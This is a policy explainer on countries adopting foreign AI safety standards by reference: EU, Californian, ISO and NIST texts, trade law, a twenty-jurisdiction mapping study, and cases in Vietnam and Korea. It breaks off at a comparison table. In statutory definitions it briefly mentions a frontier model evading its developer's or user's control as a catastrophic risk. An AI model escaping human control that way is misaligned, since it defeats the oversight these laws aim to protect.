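# How Countries That Adopt Foreign AI Safety Standards by Reference Affect or Miss Frontier Risks

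## What does it mean to adopt a foreign AI safety standard by reference?

A country adopts a foreign AI safety standard by reference when its own law names a safety text from elsewhere and gives that text legal force without reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Governments have long used it for toys, pressure vessels and electrical fittings, where engineers have already agreed on a specification and legislatures do not want to write their own. Governments now use it for AI as well. The AI texts available to adopt come from the European Union, the US federal government, California, and the committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

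The standard-setter is the body that wrote the text. An adopting state, as used here, is a country that takes its AI safety requirements from such a text and hosts no company training the most capable AI models. Most countries are in that position. If they borrow a standard, they have a law about firms based mostly abroad, and they did not choose its wording. Whether such a law does anything to reduce the gravest AI risks depends first on what the country has borrowed, because "adopt" covers several legal acts with quite different effects.

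### Standards, regulations and checks

The usual definitions come from trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that limits how far product rules may obstruct trade, defines a standard as a document from a recognized body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods. Compliance with a standard is voluntary. A technical regulation covers the same sort of matter, but compliance is mandatory. When a minister orders firms to follow a named ISO document, that document becomes the content of a binding rule without any change to its text.

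Conformity assessment, as the treaty defines it, is any procedure for determining whether a product meets the requirements, from sampling and inspection to accrediting the inspectors themselves. In AI, it ranges from a company's own declaration to an outside audit. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and controls through which a firm runs its AI work. An auditor can certify that a firm has such a system without testing what any particular model can do, because the certificate covers only the firm's management.

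A country can adopt the text of a foreign standard without relying on foreign checks of compliance, or it can accept foreign certificates while keeping its own text. Doing either well takes enforcement capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, access, equipment and money to check a claim of compliance and act on the result.

### Frontier models, frontier risk and the two layers

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. A statute needs a more measurable definition, and legislators have mostly settled on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible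 tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenues together with those of their affiliates exceed $500 million, have heavier duties.

Frontier risk means severe harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. California law defines a narrower term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or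 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

A bank's loan-screening tool and a hospital's triage assistant may both run on one developer's model. The trained model is the model layer, and the products built on it belong to the system layer. New York's frontier law applies to the model layer. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. This is awkward for an adopting state because nearly all its AI firms work at the system layer, while the capabilities behind frontier risk come from the model.

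### Five forms of borrowing

The sample clauses below are invented, and barer than a careful drafter would allow.

| Form | Sample clause | What the local regulator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Static reference | "A provider shall maintain a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023." | Whether the provider conforms to that edition |
| Dynamic reference | "A developer shall follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as amended from time to time." | Whether the developer follows the code as it stands that day |
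| Deemed compliance | "The Authority shall treat a developer that complies with the named foreign act as complying with Part 3 of this Act." | Whether the developer really meets the foreign act |
| Reliance on foreign test results | "In reaching its decision, the Authority may rely on an evaluation by a recognized foreign authority." | The whole question, with the foreign evaluation as evidence |
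| National adoption of an ISO text | "The Institute adopts ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as a national standard." | Nothing, until a law or a contract makes the standard compulsory |

The first two forms differ by a few words, and drafters sometimes use both in one document. The trade treaty takes its vocabulary from "the sixth edition of the ISO/IEC Guide 2: 1991", a static reference, so a seventh edition would change nothing in the treaty. Article 1.6 uses dynamic wording, under which the treaty's mentions of regulations and standards include "any amendments thereto". A static reference becomes outdated over time, but a dynamic one lets a country's rules change without a domestic vote.

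A law can treat a promise to follow foreign rules as a way of meeting its own requirements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill as introduced and not a law, a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead meet that condition by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. It could also meet the condition by agreeing to give a US federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill doesn't specify a date or edition of the EU requirements, so a court would have to decide whether later revisions counted.

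Reliance is the most cautious form, since the local authority may read the foreign evaluation and still refuse. Adopting an ISO text as a national standard has the mildest legal effect. Colombia has done this with ISO/IEC 42001. Baker McKenzie's *Colombia adopts the first certifiable international standard for AI systems* (2025) describes the adoption as an opportunity for local organizations to obtain certificates, which they are not required to do.

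US state laws give AI standards a range of legal effects between a duty to follow them and a mere opportunity to do so. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares how legislatures treat ISO 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Colorado's original AI act required firms that deploy AI systems to run a risk program in line with one of these or a similar framework. It also gave firms that complied an affirmative defense, a ground on which a defendant can defeat a claim. A state working group later proposed deleting the references to the frameworks. Texas offers the defense but does not require the risk program. California asks large frontier developers to disclose how they approach incorporating national and international standards, and a bill in Washington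 State would presume that a firm following NIST or ISO conforms to the statute. Even without a statute, Fryc points out, US courts accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Knowing that a country "uses ISO 42001" therefore tells us little about the standard's legal effect, which depends on the wording of the clause that cites it.

### Copying and direct effect

A legal transplant copies foreign text into domestic law instead of referring to it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates frontier AI, is a clear example within one country. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments the governor signed in March 2026 replaced much of the original act with California's language, including a definition of a frontier model "lifted nearly verbatim".

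A jurisdiction that copies another's rules can edit them. New York gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days, and it set a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The original New York act also required an annual independent audit and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but New York dropped both provisions to align with California, which had neither. Copied rules also don't update automatically. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If California changes the definition, New York's wording will stay the same until the New York legislature amends it.

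The AI Act binds EU member states directly, so they do not adopt it by reference. It is an EU regulation, and under the EU treaties a regulation needs no national act of adoption. Portuguese ministers and members of parliament, for example, took part in making the act, and a dispute about it can end in a court with a Portuguese judge. A country outside the Union that names the act in its own statute gets the text without the votes, the court, or the European Commission's powers over the companies concerned.

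### A real clause: federal equivalence in three US states

The most carefully drafted deemed-compliance clauses for frontier AI are in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. They refer to federal rather than foreign texts, but a country adopting a foreign standard would need the same mechanics. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) compares the three.

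A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then declare to the agency that it intends to comply by meeting the federal document. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal text. If the developer falls short of that text, it violates state law. In California and New York, the agency must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

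The California and New York agencies may designate a federal text, but under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the Illinois agency "shall" do so. The Illinois clause also reaches further, because a developer using the designated text satisfies the whole act, not only the reporting duty. In return, the federal text must also require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's.

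The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer on the federal route to send the state a copy of every incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. California's clause has no such requirement, and a federal text can qualify under it without requiring any report to the state. A developer could therefore comply fully with California law while the state's Office of Emergency Services learned of an incident late or never. For a small country far from the developer, the copy requirement may matter more than the rest of the clause.

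State clauses that recognize federal AI standards have barely been tested. When Morrison Foerster wrote about them in September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework for states to recognize. The firm reads the clauses partly as a defensive measure, since a court is less likely to find that federal law has displaced a state law that already makes room for federal standards. An adopting country could copy the wording almost unchanged, replacing "federal" with "foreign", but it would lack the attorney general who makes the clause credible in California by being able to sue developers where they are based.

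### Why governments borrow

The most obvious reason to adopt a foreign standard by reference is cost. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that governments that refer to existing standards avoid writing their own technical requirements, which impose extra expense on firms selling in many markets. The Chamber represents businesses, which prefer a single set of rules, but governments also have reason to accept its argument. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists cannot write a credible testing protocol for models it has never had access to.

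A state that adopts a foreign standard with a one-line reference also saves the years of committee work needed to write its own. But this doesn't shorten the wait for the standard-setter to finish, and the same paper acknowledges that standards bodies are often slow compared with the technology.

Credibility is another reason to adopt a foreign standard. A recognized name in the statute reassures investors and trading partners, and Baker McKenzie recommends certification to Colombian firms for much the same reason. But a standard can provide this reassurance without changing what anyone does. Compliance theater is visible conformity with a rule that leaves the conduct or the risk unchanged, and a government that adopts a standard mainly to improve its own reputation has little reason to look for it. The Chamber is enthusiastic about standards but accepts that they cannot extend regulation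 or replace the role of governments.

Trade law also pushes countries toward international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement requires members to use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete as a basis for their technical regulations. A member may depart from them if they would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of meeting a legitimate objective, and the treaty's list of such objectives includes national security and human health or safety. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues one of the listed objectives and follows an international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This gives a small country that wants to avoid a dispute a strong reason to adopt ISO standards by reference.

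People who cite Article 2.4 tend to overestimate how clearly it covers frontier AI. The treaty defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO is the obvious candidate, but the European Union and the California Legislature do not qualify, so the duty in Article 2.4 does not favor their texts. Foreign regulations fall under the softer Article 2.7, which calls on members to give "positive consideration" to accepting them as equivalent, and Article 6.1 does something similar for foreign test results. The agreement also excludes services. A model inside a robot is part of a product, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, so the agreement arguably does not apply to it. The agreement therefore gives countries more legal reason to adopt ISO's management standards than to adopt the texts that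 address frontier models by name.

Bilateral deals can go much further than reliance. In October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the US government calls legally binding in USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Article 2.2, in the copy hosted by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, requires Malaysia to admit US goods that comply with applicable US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". The Malaysian regulator therefore loses the power to ask for a further check. CodeBlue's *Trade Deal Compels Malaysia To Accept US Food Safety, Agricultural Standards* (2025) reports that Malaysia must also recognize US food and agricultural rules as satisfying its own import requirements and accept US official certificates as proof. JD Supra's *Trump Administration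 strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* reports that both Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to accept vehicles built to US standards and to accept prior marketing authorizations from the US Food and Drug Administration.

These promises concern goods, and the Malaysian agreement had not yet entered into force when Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement* (2025) described it at the end of October 2025. Article 2.2 does not settle what Malaysia may ask of a US company offering a model online, but it does show what a larger partner can obtain. A similar clause about AI services would make borrowing a treaty duty rather than a choice, and would take away the adopting state's right to run its own test.

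### Who makes the law, and who may read it

An old constitutional objection to dynamic reference is that citizens elect a legislature to make their laws, but dynamic reference lets outsiders change them. If a statute binds firms to a foreign code "as amended", officials in Brussels or members of an ISO committee can change those firms' legal duties without a vote, a debate or even a notice in the adopting state. They answer to other people and may revise the text for reasons unrelated to the borrower. US federal practice addresses this concern because the Office of the Federal Register approves incorporation only of a specific edition, and an agency that wants the next one must amend its rule. In 2015, Canada's Parliament instead gave federal regulators a general power to incorporate outside documents as amended from time to time.

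A legislature that adopts a foreign standard dynamically, so that later revisions apply automatically, can legally repeal the reference on any sitting day, as defenders of this approach point out. In practice, this safeguard depends on someone in the ministry reading each revision and telling the minister when one goes wrong, and countries borrow standards partly because they lack such people. The Californian model is a better safeguard. It ties the reference to a test of equivalence and requires an agency to withdraw recognition if the foreign standard falls below it, so the foreign body can raise the requirement but cannot quietly lower it. Someone must still read the revisions, but they have a specific test to check them against.

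The objection is also stronger against some standard-setters than others. A country can join ISO and send delegates, and the WTO agreement urges members to take a full part in drafting international standards "within the limits of their resources". An adopting country has no such seat in the European Parliament or the California legislature. But a vague reference can delegate as much as a dynamic one. Fryc notes that most US state bills accept some other framework of similar standing without specifying who decides which frameworks qualify. New York's S 1169 is an exception, as it would let the attorney general name them.

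The second dispute concerns access. ISO sells its standards, so if a statute requires conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, anyone who wants to know what the law requires may have to buy the standard. There is a long-standing principle that people must be able to read the law that binds them, and courts on both sides of the Atlantic have recently had to apply it to standards bodies.

In Europe, Public.Resource.Org, a US nonprofit that puts legal materials online, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to comply with EU law. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice reversed that decision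 in March 2024. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosure. It did not rule that the standards had lost their copyright. The court's reasoning seems to extend to the harmonised standards now being prepared for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

The American copyright litigation had a similar result. Several standards organizations, led by ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting their documents. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that fair use covers the non-commercial posting of standards that agencies have incorporated into law. It, too, left open whether incorporation ends the copyright.

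Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the drafting, and that fewer useful standards would be written if a document became free whenever a statute referenced it. This argument has some merit, though volunteers on the committees do much of the work and their employers pay for it. A government can also buy a national license or arrange free read-only access, and Canada's 2015 legislation requires regulators to ensure that incorporated documents are accessible. Neither court's ruling binds adopting states elsewhere, so they have to make their own arrangements with the publisher. California's statute, the EU's code of practice and NIST's framework are all free to read, so a country that borrows the texts closest to frontier risk will rarely meet a paywall, while one that follows the WTO's preference for ISO standards usually will.

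## What have countries actually borrowed so far?

Countries that host no frontier developer have borrowed terms and categories from foreign AI law far more often than binding duties. The fullest evidence is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., August 2026), a survey of AI rules in nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. It records what each provision requires, of whom, and with what legal force. The survey looked for rules on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can perform many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these.

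### How the mapping works

Four of the nineteen countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile), three in Africa (Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria) and two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The other six are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore and Australia. The paper calls them AI middle powers, meaning that they host no frontier developer but matter as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. Its test for a frontier developer is California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, applied to outside estimates of each model's compute. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below that threshold. Some of the nineteen, such as the United Kingdom, write most of their own rules and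 so are not adopting states.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between June 8 and July 30, 2026, and accepted only primary texts. A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognized subclass such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. The team extracted every provision from these texts in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and breach monitoring, and serious incident reporting. Language models proposed most of the codings, a researcher checked each one against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

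The team recorded a "confirmed absence" where a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas. These make up 205 of the 587 records. Policy trackers usually list only what exists, so a country with no incident-reporting rule looks the same as one that nobody has checked. The team found no qualifying text at all for South Africa, where the only candidate was a draft national policy withdrawn in April 2026. Schwab and colleagues accept that a better-resourced search, or one by native speakers, could overturn some of the confirmed absences.

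The mapping has other limits. The authors chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so its percentages describe these twenty jurisdictions, not the world. They read Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts through AI-assisted translation, and they left out defense and national security. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the mapping shows the EU as the most complete regulator. By default each section of a text counts as one record, so a long set of recommendations can count for more than a short statute.

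The mapping's main limitation is that it covers only law on paper. One Japanese interviewee said companies treat ministry guidance as an order, although Japan has no binding provision in the dataset. The paper is also a working draft and contains some inconsistencies. For example, its summary table shows Taiwan as having rules on evaluation, while the text lists Taiwan among the places that have none.

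### What the counts show

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 texts. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. These include France and Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies directly, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa, where it does not. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, but none puts a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model.

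Sixteen jurisdictions have rules on evaluating AI, with 136 provisions among them, but only six are binding. Ninety provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party; some are counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Most of the provisions that call for safety testing name a test but set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so a developer can hardly fail it. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

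Provisions in the other areas also require little. Fewer than a quarter of those on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to an authority. Only three of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU law, and the third covers Brazil's courts.

The most direct measure of borrowing is the number of cross-references. Eight texts refer to the AI Act or to the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amends it. The paper does not list the eight, but it notes that cross-references cluster in the EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore, so some of them are probably the EU's own codes and guidelines explaining its law. Probably fewer than eight countries outside the EU name the AI Act in a legal text, and a text can name a law as background without giving it any force.

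The count is also limited to references from one text in the dataset to another, and the dataset excludes US law and most voluntary standards. It would not include a decree that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory, or a statute that copied the AI Act without naming it. The mapping is therefore good evidence that few of these countries incorporate the EU's frontier rules by reference, but weak evidence about their use of ISO standards.

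Such adoption is rare partly because there is little to adopt. Schwab and colleagues point out that the EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Its code of practice has the most detailed safety measures, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone else, so a country that made the code compulsory would be stricter than the EU.

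Countries borrow vocabulary much more easily. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a closely related term. Most of these definitions are in guidance and strategies, and only five of the twenty binding texts have one. Drafters also prefer the narrower term "generative AI", which appears in 27 of the 52 definitions, while "general-purpose AI" appears in eight.

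Other countries have also borrowed the EU's high-risk categories. The AI Act has one set of rules for systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit, and another for general-purpose models. Other countries have mostly adopted the first. In the sample, evaluation duties outside Korea applied to systems according to their use, and no country had adopted the EU's class of general-purpose models by name. This is understandable, because rules about use fall on hospitals, banks and employers, which a government already supervises, while rules about models fall on a few companies abroad. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the dataset existed before they had any AI role.

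### Vietnam: a copy that lost its frontier chapter

Vietnam, which is outside the sample, came close to copying the EU's rules for the most capable models. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a draft AI law dated October 10, defined systemic risk in words very close to the AI Act's, as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model would be classed as having systemic risk if it had such capabilities, if it passed a technical threshold set by the government, or if a national AI committee designated it. Its provider would then have much the same duties as under Article 55 of the AI Act: to evaluate the model with standardized tools, run adversarial tests, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

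The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), passed two months later on December 10 and in force since March 1, 2026, dropped almost all of this. It mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should invest in. But it keeps the EU's approach to AI systems, defining them much as the AI Act does, separating providers from deployers, and sorting systems into high, medium and low risk. Decree 142, which the government issued on April 30, 2026, fills in the details.

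| Subject | Draft of October 2025 | Law 134/2025 | Decree 142/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | Testing, risk management, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | No duties specific to such models | Risk classes apply to systems, and to a model only as part of one |
| Foreign assessments | Valid once a Vietnamese authority recognizes them, on listed grounds | The state "encourages" mutual recognition | Reported acceptance of equivalent international documentation |
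| Serious incidents | Prompt report to the authorities | Developers and providers must act and notify the authorities | First report within 72 hours or five working days |
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Local entity or agent | Local contact point, plus a presence or representative if certification is compulsory | No added local operations requirement |

The Vietnamese law is strictest on conformity assessment. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before it enters service and again after a significant change. The prime minister lists the high-risk systems and decides which of them need a certificate from a registered or recognized body. For the rest, the provider may assess its own system or hire such a body. This follows the general pattern of the AI Act, which also lets many providers of high-risk systems do their own assessments.

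The exclusion of models comes from Article 6 of the decree, which Nam Dương reproduces in English in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal column in the newspaper Lao Dong. Under the article, classification "does not apply to artificial intelligence models" unless a model is a component of a specific system. A chat assistant sold in Vietnam is a system, so its provider must classify it. But the provider classifies it by its use and its effect on users, and the underlying model's dangerous capabilities are not a separate ground for a higher class. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* warns local startups that building on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can change a system's risk level and oblige them to classify it again. The startup then has to do this work even though it knows less about the model than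 its developer does.

Vietnam's limits on disclosure make this problem harder to fix. Under Article 14 of the law, a provider of a high-risk system must explain its purpose, its main types of input data and its risk controls, but need not reveal source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Article 28 is broader, requiring companies under inspection to hand over technical files, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident. The National Assembly also required officials to keep source code and algorithms confidential, which suggests it expected them to see some.

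The decree seems to narrow this again. According to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, companies need to disclose only information within their lawful access and control, and generally not source code, parameters or raw training data. A Vietnamese company that rents a foreign model over the internet has no access to the developer's internal test results, so it cannot disclose them, and the classification rules do not direct the regulator to the developer instead.

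Vietnam also cut back its provisions on foreign assessments between the draft and the law. The draft had a full article on recognition, under which a foreign result would count only if it offered at least the protection that Vietnamese law requires. The government would publish a list of the countries and bodies it recognized, and officials could still ask for further tests if they doubted a result or if conditions of use in Vietnam were different. The enacted law replaces this well-designed reliance clause with a single sentence encouraging mutual recognition.

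Tilleke & Gibbins report that the decree recognizes equivalent international technical documentation standards, though their summary does not name any. A company could presumably reuse a file prepared for the EU. Accepting the format of a file is a smaller step than accepting a foreign regulator's finding that a system is safe. Vietnam may be able to accept such findings through unilateral recognition, in which a Vietnamese body accepts a foreign result without any agreement between the two countries. The Government of Vietnam defines this in a general text on conformity assessment that is not specific to AI.

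Much of what was needed to implement the decree was not in place when it took effect on May 1, 2026. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) noted that month that it was unclear which organizations were licensed to assess conformity. In early June, the prime minister's list of high-risk systems was still pending and the online portal for notifications had not opened. The government had also dropped a local operations requirement for foreign companies, which Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* records was in the February consultation draft but not in the final decree.

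One provision of the decree does bear on frontier risk. According to Viet An Law, a provider must send a first report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or a loss-of-control incident, and within five working days for other serious incidents. The deployer must report if nobody can reach the provider. The duty applies only after serious harm has occurred, but it covers systems in every risk class.

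### Korea: a threshold of its own

Apart from the EU, Korea is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that has passed binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act of 2025 and the decree under it don't name the EU's AI Act or copy its wording. Korea borrowed the EU's method of using a compute threshold but set the threshold at a different level.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider may argue otherwise. Schwab and colleagues describe the Korean test as three conditions that a model must meet together: at least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a sufficiently severe potential impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore meet the EU's threshold but not Korea's. Korea's number is the same as California's, but that doesn't show that Korea borrowed it.

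The paper contradicts itself on what Korea requires of developers. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The wording of the act supports the abstract. Article 30 is mainly about state support for voluntary verification and certification. Under it, companies that develop or offer "high-impact" AI, a category based on uses such as health care and energy, are to make an effort to get their systems verified first. This duty is weak and does not depend on how capable the model is. The team read the Korean in translation, which may have caused the error.

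The firm duty is in Article 32, which requires companies whose systems are above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. In the mapping, these duties count as risk assessment, not evaluation. The two are hard to separate, since a developer would struggle to assess a frontier model's risks without testing it. But the act does not prescribe a test, and it leaves the assessment to the developer.

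The EU has a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found none in Korea's act or its decree. The only Korean reporting rule in the dataset comes from voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A draft notice for operators above the threshold was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may fill some of the gap.

### Colombia and Switzerland: borrowing without a duty

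Colombia has adopted all of ISO/IEC 42001, but only as a voluntary national standard. A later law could make it compulsory in a single line, which would be real incorporation by reference. Even then, most of the firms seeking certificates would be using other companies' models.

Switzerland has formally borrowed even less. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss text that met their test, and it is not binding. They confirmed that Switzerland had nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting for general-purpose AI. An expert reviewer attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach abroad. The act covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so Swiss exporters have to comply anyway, and a developer that serves both markets may use the same safeguards in both. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention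 and not to copy the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues found no duty in that convention aimed at general-purpose models.

The Swiss approach costs almost nothing, but it depends on what developers choose to do. No Swiss authority can demand the documents that a developer sends to Brussels, and the developer would break no Swiss rule by offering a different version in Switzerland. Commentators disagree about how likely that is. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere while giving full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda, also cited there, had argued some months earlier that signatories have good reason to use the measures in the EU's code worldwide, because those measures apply to the model itself. If Iradukunda is right, Swiss users benefit from the safeguards but still don't get the documentation.

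### Countries with a treaty reason to follow the EU

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and in return they adopt the EU laws that govern it. An EU law applies to them only after a joint committee with the EU adds it to the EEA Agreement, sometimes with changes. Norway then usually passes a short statute under which the EU regulation applies as Norwegian law. This is incorporation by reference in the strict sense, and it would bring in the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models along with the rest of the Act.

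Norway's government put a bill of this kind for the AI Act out for consultation in June 2025, before the EEA Joint Committee had added the act to the EEA Agreement. The European Commission supervises developers of frontier models under the AI Act, but a separate EFTA authority normally does the Commission's work in the three EFTA states in the EEA. The committee's decision therefore matters for frontier models in particular, because it bears on which of the two would supervise a developer in California.

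Countries that have applied to join the EU have to bring their laws into line with EU law, including the AI Act, before they join. The act does not bind them until they are members, so to apply it sooner they would have to copy it into a national statute and find their own regulator. They also have reason to wait, since the act will apply directly once they join. Ukraine's digital ministry set out a gradual path in 2023, with voluntary tools first and a law modeled on the AI Act later.

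If these countries adopt the AI Act in full, it will be because a treaty or a membership application requires it. Their example would therefore be weak evidence of what a country with a free choice would do.

### Few countries have copied the EU law

Few countries have followed the EU's AI Act since it passed in 2024, although many people expected them to, as dozens had followed the EU's data protection law. Four countries in the mapping (Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) have bills that would put binding duties on AI model providers. None had passed by the end of July 2026, and Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill to go further in its present form. One of them said that the government's revised text was closely modeled on the AI Act and that universities, companies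 and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Countries with more developed AI industries have mostly chosen other methods. Japan works through guidance and government purchasing, Singapore publishes testing tools, and India relies on guidelines and existing regulators. Canada is expanding its evaluation institute, and an expert there did not expect a general AI law. Vietnam included the EU's frontier chapter in a draft but later removed it.

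The EU's difficulties may be part of the reason. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, says that repeated delays and the political repercussions of enforcing the act against American companies have made it a weaker example for other countries. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. The mapping suggests that most of them already do, but it cannot show why. A ministry may have considered and rejected the EU's rules for AI models, or it may never have had the staff to consider them.

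A count of copied statutes understates the EU's influence. Its definitions and high-risk categories appear in laws that never mention it, and companies that sell in Europe follow its rules whatever their home governments do. The bills in Brazil and Kenya could also still pass, which would noticeably change the count in a sample of twenty. But the EU's influence is strongest in the AI Act's rules on uses of AI. Korea has the nearest equivalent in force to the Act's rules on frontier models, and it wrote its own text.

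## Which frontier risks do the borrowed standards reach, and which do they miss?

Most adopting states have taken the EU's categories of high-risk uses and left out its rules for the most capable models. States that wanted to borrow more would mainly choose among five texts: the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, the Hiroshima code of conduct that the G7 governments published in 2023, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001. The EU code, SB 53 and the Hiroshima code name the hazards behind frontier risk. Only the EU code directs a developer to test its model and hold it back if the risk is too high, and the developer sets that threshold.

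### The five texts compared

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission notes that the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. SB 53 is binding but mainly requires disclosure. The Hiroshima code is a voluntary list of actions for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and ISO/IEC 42001 are for any organization that builds or uses AI, not only frontier developers.

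| | EU code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | G7 Hiroshima code | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
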